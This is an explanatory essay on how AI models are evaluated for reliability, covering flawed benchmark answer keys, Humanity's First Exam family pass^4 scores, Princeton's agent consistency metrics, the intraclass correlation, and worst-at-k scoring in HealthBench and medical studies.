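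Newer tests have the same problem. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, analysed this test of expert knowledge and found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading. The experts who reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each. Easy tests have a practical advantage because almost anyone can check the answers, but the questions can still be unclear.

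### Fifteen old tests, cleaned

Vendrow and colleagues took questions from fifteen older tests covering mathematics, logic, reading, tables, common sense and pictures. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer key and removed faulty questions. They call the results platinum benchmarks, meaning tests clean enough for a score of 100% to be possible.

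Some of the faults were obvious. In one problem, the reader has 14 bags of cookies and must say how many bags there are, but the answer in the key was 2. Another problem began with ten stalls of cows and later mentioned "each of the twenty stalls". A third question was whether a baby in a photograph had socks on, which was impossible to tell from the picture. Picture questions had the most faults, and the researchers removed 352 of 600.

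The next table shows the effect on four of the tests. The error rates are averages over 24 model versions.

| Test | Questions removed | Error rate before cleaning | Error rate after cleaning | Share of errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic stories) | 27 of 300 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 77% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 26 of 300 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 86 of 250 | 22.5% | 6.0% | 82% |
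| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 10% |

The assumption about faulty tests was therefore about half right for GSM8K and almost entirely wrong for Winograd. In one Winograd question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee.

OpenAI's o1, running at high reasoning effort, did best. It made no errors on ten of the fourteen tests without pictures, and 13 errors in total on the other four. The paper's introduction states that for most of the tasks no leading model achieved a perfect score. This claim is too strong, because the paper's own results show at least one perfect score on ten of the fifteen tests, although no model was perfect on GSM8K, SQuAD2.0 or Winograd. Weaker models did much worse. Mistral Small, for example, had an average error rate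 of 11%. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier.

A model can get a perfect score on a cleaned test and still fail on similar questions. If it answers all 274 of the cleaned GSM8K questions correctly, its failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 1.1%, by the usual 95% bound. For the smallest cleaned test, which has 100 questions, the bound is 3%. For a company that handles 10,000 simple requests a day, a failure rate between 0 and 1.1% would mean anywhere from no failures to about 110 a day.

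The cleaning also has limits. The researchers didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key, so they would have missed a fault if all the models read an ambiguous question the way its writer did. Human checkers also make mistakes. Another team had already reviewed 100 mathematics questions, and the two teams disagreed on one, where a reviewer on the other team had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Finally, real users ask ambiguous questions. A good assistant would ask what they meant, but a test that removes such questions can't measure whether a model does so.

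### Two ways to fail an easy question

A clean answer key also makes individual failures worth studying. Vendrow and colleagues noticed two patterns in the failures and generated more questions that fit each pattern to see how often the models failed.

When asked which of two events in a passage happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that the Russian blockade of Azov came before the Treaty of Constantinople, but still answered with the blockade. Other models had no trouble with this kind of question.

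The second pattern appeared in a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one problem, a school has 67 classrooms with 66 students each, and each bus has six seats. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737. It then rounded up to 738, explaining that there can't be a fraction of a bus, although 737 is a whole number. This mistake was more common when the answer had few divisors, as 737 does. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, the model wrongly rounded up 20% of the time.

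A user who knew about the first weakness could avoid it by asking which event came first. The second is harder to avoid, because the model solves most problems of this kind and a user planning a school trip would have no reason to suspect that the number of buses has few divisors.

### Four versions of each question

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It tests much newer models, and it repeats and varies the questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, describe 544 prompts, some with images, that cover 20 basic abilities. The prompts form 136 families of four, and each family grew from a seed prompt that had to be simple, easy to relate to, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The other three prompts change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam'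 Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue.

The researchers tested 18 models and collected six answers to each prompt, or 3,264 answers per model. Their main score, family pass^4, is the estimated chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. It is stricter than worst-case accuracy based on a single answer to each version, because the model must get every version right four times instead of once.

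Six answers per prompt are enough to estimate a family's score. For a prompt with c right answers out of six, the counting formula for pass^k gives C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). The family's score is the product of the results for its four prompts. Suppose a model makes one mistake in an imaginary family about mugs.

| Prompt | Right answers | Chance that four chosen answers are all right |
|---|---|---|
| Count the mugs without steam | 6 of 6 | 15/15 |
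| The same question in other words | 6 of 6 | 15/15 |
| Count the candles without a flame | 5 of 6 | 5/15 |
| The mugs in a different arrangement | 6 of 6 | 15/15 |

The model got 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but the family's score is only 33%. A second mistake on the candle prompt would lower it to 7%, and a third to zero. If the second mistake were on a different prompt, the score would be 11%. The benchmark score is the average over all 136 families.

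### The results

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on average, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. The lowest score among the twelve models in Kelly and colleagues' main chart was 18.6%.

Faisal also writes that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", which is a misreading. The missing 7.6% is the estimated chance of at least one failure in 16 attempts at a family. These models should get a single question from the test wrong 2% to 4% of the time.

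The chart's error bars matter when comparing the leaders. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five points either way, and each family accounts for 0.7 points. The test can separate the best of the five models from the worst, but not two that are a couple of points apart.

### Slips and blind spots

Kelly and colleagues compare family pass^4 with family pass@4, for which one success is enough. The five best models all scored 100% on family pass@4. The difference between the two scores, which the researchers call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models.

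A large gap can come from prompts that a model always fails, as well as from answers that vary. Suppose a model always succeeds on three prompts in a family and always fails on the fourth. It gets full credit for succeeding at least once and no credit for succeeding every time, so its gap on that family is 100 points, even though its result on each prompt never changes. Three imaginary models that each get about 98% of their answers right show how much the pattern of failures matters.

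| How the model fails | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| A 2% chance of failing any prompt on each attempt | 72% |
| Always fails 11 prompts, each in a different family | 92% |
| Always fails every prompt in three families | 98% |

The leading models look more like the second row than the first. The lowest of their five scores is 80.5%, well above the 72% that random slips would produce even at the group's highest average accuracy.

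GPT-6.2 Astra's score allows a closer estimate. Under the counting formula, any family with a wrong answer loses at least two-thirds of its credit. Astra lost about ten families' worth of credit, so all its mistakes must fall within 11 to 15 families. If its average accuracy was 98%, it gave about 65 wrong answers, an average of at least four per affected family. The same number of mistakes scattered at random would have affected about 50 families.

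Most of Astra's failures on this test are therefore probably repeated failures on a few prompts. Repeating the same prompt would seldom fix them, though rewording it might.

Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these prompts than with text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a picture reasons from the wrong facts, however long it continues. Such a model lacks part of an ability that people take for granted, which weakens the idea that any failure on an easy question is a failure of dependability. The 73% depends on the mix of prompts. If half of the prompts were visual, for example, the models would have failed on them about 2.7 times as often as on the others.

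Users need to know when a model will fail more than they need to know whether to call the failures a lack of ability or a lack of dependability. If a model always miscounted boxes in photographs, a warehouse could stop using it for that task. But a model that counts the boxes correctly in three arrangements and wrongly in a fourth gives the warehouse no obvious rule for when to use it.

### How far to trust the exam

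One of Google's own language models marks the answers. If this judge wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would score 85%, about the same as the average of the five leaders. But random marking errors can't explain most of the mistakes, because Astra's fall in so few families. The judge could also favour answers written in the style of Google's models. Short answers, such as a number or a list of colours, leave little room for that, and people could check the marking directly.

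If the answer key were wrong for five of the 544 prompts, each in a different family, no model could score above about 96%. Vendrow and colleagues had to remove enough picture questions to make this a serious concern. People can disagree, for instance, about whether a mug is in the foreground. The first prompts to check for a wrong answer key would be those that every model fails every time.

People will also sometimes make mistakes when they read five coloured words and pick out the third letter of each, though Kelly and colleagues describe the prompts as straightforward for people. Somebody with a 99% chance of answering any prompt correctly would have a family pass^4 of 85%, slightly below the average of the five best models. To show that people are more dependable than these models, researchers would need to have people answer the same prompts repeatedly without remembering their earlier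 answers.

The models had no tools in this test. Many products let a model enlarge part of an image or write a short program to pick out letters, and either could prevent some of these mistakes. The scores are therefore a better guide to the models alone than to the products built on them.

LSDI (2026), an Italian website, points out that a test from Google DeepMind is not an independent evaluation. Google chose the prompts and the scoring, and it ranks its own models alongside those of its competitors. An OpenAI model ranks first, which is some evidence against crude favouritism. But Google writes in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models have made significant progress on the exam over the last six months. Google could therefore measure progress on the exam before releasing it publicly, and its developers may have had a chance to work on the weaknesses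 it revealed. Outsiders can examine about a fifth of the prompts. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also prevents outsiders from checking the full answer key.

New questions will come from a public competition on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science contests. It runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This finds weaknesses quickly, but the failure rate on these questions won't match the rate in everyday use. Some failures will also be due to chance, but rerunning each submission several times before accepting it would remove most of these.

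## Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

The family scores in Humanity's First Exam, like every pass^k score, rise when a model gets more questions right, even if it is no more consistent. Suppose an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, and after an upgrade it always solves 80%. Its pass^8 rises from 60% to 80%, although it was already perfectly consistent before the upgrade. To find out whether newer agents are more consistent as well as more capable, researchers need a measure that doesn't rise with accuracy alone. The best-known attempt is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, released in February 2026 by six researchers whose work on agents comes mostly from Princeton, and later published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The paper concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

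### Outcome consistency

Their measure of whether repeated trials of a task end the same way is called outcome consistency. If p̂ is the observed share of successes on a task, then

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all its trials succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The two agents in the shop example both have an average accuracy of 67%, but their outcome consistency differs.

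| Task | First agent | Score | Second agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Exchange a pair of shoes | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Split a refund between two cards | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| Average | 67% | 0.50 | 67% | 1 |

The second agent gets as much credit for always failing the refund task as for always changing the address successfully. If p̂ equals the true success probability, the score is 2a − 1, where a is the probability that two new trials of a task have the same result. A score of 0.5 therefore means two trials have the same result 75% of the time.

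With few trials, the score is too high on average. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five trials per task it would average 0.2. Scores from tests with different numbers of trials are therefore not directly comparable.

Four readers pointed out that the first version of the paper used a faulty formula. The old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's latest results. It therefore measured only the share of tasks on which all the trials agreed. The corrected formula gives a task with four successes in five trials a score of 0.36. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reports scores from 30% to 75%. Those scores are still useful because they imply that agents had mixed results on 25% to 70% of tasks.

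### Paths, costs and disturbances

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study. Two others compare the actions an agent takes on different runs of the same task. One compares the mix of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The other compares their order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test on one run, but edits the file before reading it on the next. The mix scores 1 because it is identical, while the order scores 0.33 because two of the three steps have to change.

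Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs:

resource consistency = e^−(average of standard deviation / mean)

If these quantities typically vary by half their average, the score is 0.61.

Each of the three robustness metrics divides an agent's accuracy under one kind of change (tool failures, new data formats or reworded instructions) by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%. Because the metrics compare averages, an agent that fails on different tasks under each wording can still score 1 if its overall accuracy does not fall.

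Three metrics measure predictability. Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

The last two metrics concern safety. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule, and harm severity measures how bad the violations are when they occur.

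The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

The researchers used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They also tested five paraphrases of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details in the data, such as "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

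The first version covered 14 models released over 18 months. The published version covers 15 models released over about two years, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The next table shows five of the agents on the tracker.

| Agent | Average accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
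| Mid-ranking agent A | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Mid-ranking agent B | 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Accuracy varies by 63 points, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton University reports that the newest models are clearly more accurate than their predecessors and slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced. These results don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

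The agents cope better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. Twelve of the fifteen score at least 0.95 for tool failures, whereas scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. Across runs, the agents also repeat the same mix of actions more consistently than the same order. The researchers see this as a weakness in planning. However, part of the difference follows from the definitions, because runs with the same order of actions must also have the same mix, but not vice versa.

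The researchers also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that an agent that fails most tasks every time is very consistent, which is why the least accurate agent in the table has one of the highest outcome consistency scores.

### The share of variation between tasks

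Psychologists and medical researchers have long used another statistic, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), to check whether repeated measurements agree. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose using it for agents:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 minus the share of variance that Romanou and colleagues call brittleness, but measured with repeated trials instead of altered questions. For pass-or-fail results, the total variance is a(1 − a), where a is average accuracy. The ICC is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two agents that both have 73% accuracy but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. These values imply that pass^2,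 the chance of succeeding in both of two trials, is 66% for the first agent and 59% for the second.

Four imaginary agents show how the measures differ.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | ICC | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 99% of the time on every task | 99% | 0.96 | 0 | 92% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 0.36 | 0 | 17% |
| Always solves four tasks in five, never the fifth | 80% | 1 | 1 | 80% |
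| Always solves one task in five, never the others | 20% | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The first agent has the lowest possible ICC for the same reason that a nearly perfect model can have a brittleness of 100%. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have a low ICC because the tasks vary little in difficulty, not because the agent is erratic. But when one part of a larger system is replaced, they recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. Under that rule, a company would have to reject an upgrade from the third agent to the first.

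Both measures also depend on the choice of tasks. If an evaluator added an equal number of impossible tasks to the second agent's test, the agent's ICC would rise from 0 to 0.67 and its outcome consistency from 0.36 to 0.68, even though the agent had not changed.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question. Accuracy and ICC rose together at all three levels of difficulty. The table shows the hardest level, which has 26 questions. The last two rows can be calculated approximately from the first two.

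| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| pass^2 | 2% | 35% |

On the same trials, GPT-5 was much more likely than GPT-4o to succeed twice in a row (35% versus 2%), but its outcome consistency was much lower. GPT-4o's results usually agreed because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 could solve many of the questions, but it solved some of them only part of the time, so its results agreed less often. Someone who saw only the outcome consistency might conclude that GPT-5 was less dependable.

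### Whether reliability really lags

The same problem affects the comparison of agents on the Princeton tracker. If the tracker averages accuracy and consistency over the two benchmarks in the same way, pass^2 is about 10% for the least accurate agent and about 75% for the most accurate, a difference that a customer repeating a request would notice. Their outcome consistency scores are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.85. These scores support the claim that the agents' results on a task vary almost as much as before, but not that the agents have barely improved.

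Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. It can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is average accuracy, so an agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1, while one with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* responds to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would automatically be reliable. It accepts this for perfect accuracy but points out that current agents are far from it on realistic tests. Agents with equal accuracy can still differ in consistency, as the two mid-ranking agents in the table do.

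The overall reliability score depends much more directly on accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Across the tracker's fifteen agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, had asked for an analysis of whether the metrics correlated with one another and criticised the lack of guidance on how to weight them.

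Reliability still rises slowly with accuracy, by about 0.03 for every ten points, but it also has less room to rise. The least accurate agent already scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because even weak agents score close to 1 for robustness. It might be fairer to compare how much of each shortfall from a perfect score disappears. Between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one, the failure rate falls from 83% to 25%, or by about 70%, while the shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by about 58%. By this measure, reliability improves only moderately less than accuracy. However, about three-quarters of the improvement in reliability comes from the Brier score, and so may largely reflect accuracy. The average of the consistency metrics alone rises only from 0.72 to 0.82.

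Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability could still be improving quickly, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their linear trend continued, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think that going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also fixed their list of metrics before running the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice. This makes it unlikely that they selected metrics to fit the result, but it doesn't show that the metrics measure progress well.

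Two benchmarks and five runs per task are also a small basis for a general trend. If agents get the same result on all five runs for about two-thirds of tasks, the standard error of outcome consistency is roughly 0.07 for the 26 airline tasks and 0.03 for GAIA. The airline test therefore can't reliably detect a small improvement from one model to the next, although a trend over many models is easier to see. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC took 8 to 16 trials per question to stabilize on structured tasks, and at least 32 on complex reasoning. The Princeton researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark, and acknowledge that other harnesses could give different results.

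Faults in the harness can make agents look consistent. In the first version, a missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task that involved an Excel file, and failing every time earns a perfect consistency score. Agents could also find GAIA answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites. Princeton University reports that the final version fixes these problems and shows the same general trend.

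A third benchmark gives more support to the idea that accuracy and consistency improve together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of the Princeton researchers, ran five OpenAI models five times each on 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents succeeded in 93% of trials on average, and an agent with that accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.74. With so little room for inconsistency, five agents can't show much about the general relationship.

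The finding that agents cope well with broken tools may also depend on using average accuracy. *Claw-Eval* made up to 60% of tool calls fail or run slowly. For the three models tested, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell sharply. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, which lost the least consistency, the gap between the two scores grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. These failure rates went well beyond the Princeton study's 20%, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a robustness test should report consistent success under faults as well as the average.

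### The value of failing predictably

A score that rewards consistent failure makes sense only if consistent failure is better than occasional failure. The Princeton researchers argue that it often is, because developers can fix the cause of the failures or keep the agent away from the tasks it fails.

Somebody still has to recognise such a task before the agent acts, and the agents' own confidence ratings are little help. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures. On the scientific tasks, agents that succeeded 93% of the time reported an average confidence of only 32%, and Nadgir and colleagues found that none of them clearly did better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. A company would have to use its own tests to learn which requests to withhold from the agent.

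A consistent mistake is also easier to find in testing, but does more damage if nobody looks for it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had given every customer the same wrong answer, its outcome consistency on that question would have been perfect. A single test of the question would have exposed the error, but without one, the airline could have faced a claim from every customer who relied on the answer.

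Some work benefits from variation even when the agent is competent. The researchers give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would work poorly if it produced the same ideas every time. They suggest that users choose and weight the metrics to suit the application. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same metrics, but instead of combining them into one score, it calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. With separate minimums for task success and consistency, an agent that fails every time can't pass by being consistent.

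## The worst of several answers to a health question

An answer to a health question is seldom simply right or wrong. A reply about chest pain might give the urgent advice but not ask about other symptoms. Evaluators therefore often grade such answers by giving points for each thing a good answer should contain. Worst-at-k is the counterpart of pass^k for graded scores. It is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Cao and colleagues also took the lowest score for each request, but across different wordings of it. Worst-at-k keeps the wording fixed, so the answers differ only by chance.

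### From pass or fail to a graded score

Suppose a model answers a question n times, and its scores in ascending order are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The estimate for that question is the average of the lowest score over all possible sets of k answers:

worst-at-k = the sum of sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k), for i from 1 to n − k + 1

The score sᵢ is the lowest in a set of k answers when the other k − 1 all come from the n − i answers above it. Four answers that score 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 form six possible pairs.

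| Score | Pairs in which it is the lowest | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 6 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 6 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 6 | 0.117 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a worst-at-2 of 0.47, compared with an average score of 0.60. If every score is 0 or 1, the lowest score in a set of k answers is 1 only when all k succeed. With c successes among n answers, the formula then reduces to C(c, k)/C(n, k), the usual estimate of pass^k.

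Evaluators can also set a pass mark and calculate pass^k. *Claw-Eval* does this, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test with 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, bases its pass mark on answers written by physicians. In the example above, raising the mark from 0.5 to 0.65 lowers pass^2 from 50% to 17%. Worst-at-k avoids the choice of a mark because, for scores between 0 and 1, it equals the average of pass^k over every possible mark. But a doctor can't tell from a worst-at-2 of 0.47 whether any of the answers was good enough to give to a patient. A pass mark based on physicians' own answers makes that easier to judge.

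### HealthBench

OpenAI used worst-at-k in HealthBench, a test of health conversations released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model has to answer the user's last message in each conversation. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing the criteria for a good answer. TechRound reports 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for misleading the user. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

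OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 0.32. TechRound reports that when models answered the same question 16 times, the worst score, called worst-at-16, was up to a third below the average. If o3's score fell by a full third, its worst-at-16 would be 0.40, still above GPT-4o's average. Users rarely ask a question 16 times, but 16 people might ask the same one, and worst-at-16 estimates the quality of the worst answer among them.

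The worst-at-16 score is a better way to compare models than the size of the fall, because a model that gives equally bad answers every time shows no fall at all. OpenAI said its newer models had improved greatly on worst-case performance but still had room to improve. The chart The Decoder prints beside this claim instead shows the error rate on criteria that doctors had validated with particular care. That rate can fall even if a model's answers to the same question vary as much as before.

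Several later reports on HealthBench give only average scores. In an OpenAI chart, o3 scores 59.8% and gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, scores 57.6%. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a developer's report on its medical model, lists scores of 65.1 for that model and 63.3 for GPT-5.2. The report also claims exceptional reliability for Baichuan-M3, but bases this on a low rate of invented facts (3.5%), not on repeated answers to the same question.

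Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder version, *HealthBench Professional*, based on conversations between physicians and ChatGPT. They selected 525 examples from 15,079 candidates and deliberately included more that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. These are averages too, as is the length-adjusted score that *InclusionMed* (2026) uses for the same test. A score of 59.0 could come from uniformly mediocre answers or from a mixture of excellent and poor ones.

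*PhysicianBench* (2026), a newer medical test of agents, does measure repeated success. In its 100 tasks, an agent works with electronic health records, for example to retrieve a patient's information and document a decision. The best agents completed 46% of the tasks but reliably solved only 28% over repeated attempts.

### Asking the same clinical question again

In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied worst-at-k to a different set of medical questions. They chose 60 cases from a collection of 2,069, had six models answer each case ten times, and used DeepSeek-R1 to score the answers. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, did best, but its score fell by about a third by k = 10. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to about 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost about two-thirds of their scores, and Claude 3.7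 Sonnet ended below 0.1. At a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1.0, most models' worst scores were higher and the ranking was largely the same.

These falls look steeper than HealthBench's, but the scoring is also different. The paper's list of criteria marks 18 of the 30 as all-or-nothing, although its text gives the number as 13. On an all-or-nothing question, a model with an 80% chance of success has a worst-at-10 of 11%, whereas partial credit would usually keep its lowest score well above zero. Each case has ten answers, so worst-at-10 also depends on a single answer to each case. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, so an independent group should repeat the comparison before a hospital relies on MedGPT's lead.

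Two dental studies make it possible to count the questions a model answered correctly every time. Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, asked ChatGPT-4 each of 30 questions about dental X-rays 30 times, always in a new chat. Experts graded each answer as incorrect, partially correct or correct, without knowing each other's grades. The table includes only the fully correct answers. Antony, Harikrishnan and Jayasheelan (2026), in *Accuracy and response repeatability of three large language models*, asked three models each of 60 multiple-choice questions from an undergraduate dentistry course nine times over three days.

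| Study and model | Answers per question | Average accuracy | Questions correct every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morales Morillo and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | 30 | 34.1% | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Antony and colleagues, Claude 3.5 | 9 | 97.8% | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Antony and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.3 | 9 | 98.3% | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| Antony and colleagues, Gemini 3 | 9 | 98.9% | 55 of 60 (92%) |

ChatGPT-4's results in the first study varied greatly between questions. About two-thirds of its correct answers came from the seven questions it always answered correctly, five of which needed only a yes or no. It never gave a fully correct answer to 14 others. One of these was which X-rays to take at the end of orthodontic treatment. The experts graded all 30 answers to it as completely wrong, so asking again would not have helped a dentist.

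In the second study, the errors look more like occasional slips. Gemini's six wrong answers fell on five questions, and ChatGPT's nine fell on seven. For both models, the most common of the nine answers to each question would therefore have been correct on all 60 questions. No model gave the same wrong answer nine times to any question. But the test used multiple-choice questions on textbook knowledge, which are easier than answering a patient. All three models gave varying answers to one question, and Antony and colleagues suspect that its wording was ambiguous.

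A user without an answer key might ask a question twice and trust the answer if it stays the same. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of 237 questions from China's nursing licence examination, GPT-4o gave the same answer both times to 166 questions, and 24 of those answers (14%) were wrong. DeepSeek V3 repeated its answer on 206 questions and was wrong on 14 of them (7%). Asking more times doesn't remove the problem. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, GPT-4 gave the same answer in all ten trials to 90% of the questions it got right, but also to 25% of those it got wrong.

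### When the grader is inconsistent

The lowest score also tends to go to the answer that the grader treated most harshly. Suppose a model gives 16 equally good answers that all deserve 0.60, and random grading errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected average is still 0.60, but the expected lowest score is 0.42, almost a third lower, even though the model is perfectly consistent. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, so one wrong verdict on a typical criterion could change a score by roughly 0.1.

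A grader that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount doesn't create this false fall. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which reports results for HealthBench's mental health conversations, for example, replacing the main judging model with GPT-4.1 lowered four models' averages by 0.03 to 0.05. These shifts would matter when comparing scores from different graders, but they don't measure how much one grader's verdicts vary.

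Wang and colleagues found larger disagreements about individual scores. When they replaced DeepSeek-R1 with other judging models, scores changed by about 0.23 to 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call these differences small because the models' ranking hardly changed. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a quarter of the scale is large for a measure that depends on the lowest score. Human graders would not easily settle the matter, because physicians also disagreed with one another. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa measure agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On these measures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 with physicians, and the physicians scored 0.45 with one another.

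Evaluators can measure the noise by grading one answer 16 times and seeing how far the lowest grade falls below the average. They can reduce the noise by grading every answer several times and using the mean. With four independent gradings per answer, the lowest score in the example would be about 0.51 instead of 0.42. Repeated grading doesn't correct errors that a judging model makes every time, though, and these may be most serious on safety. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four judging models with human experts and found that the models had trouble judging safety and relevance reliably.

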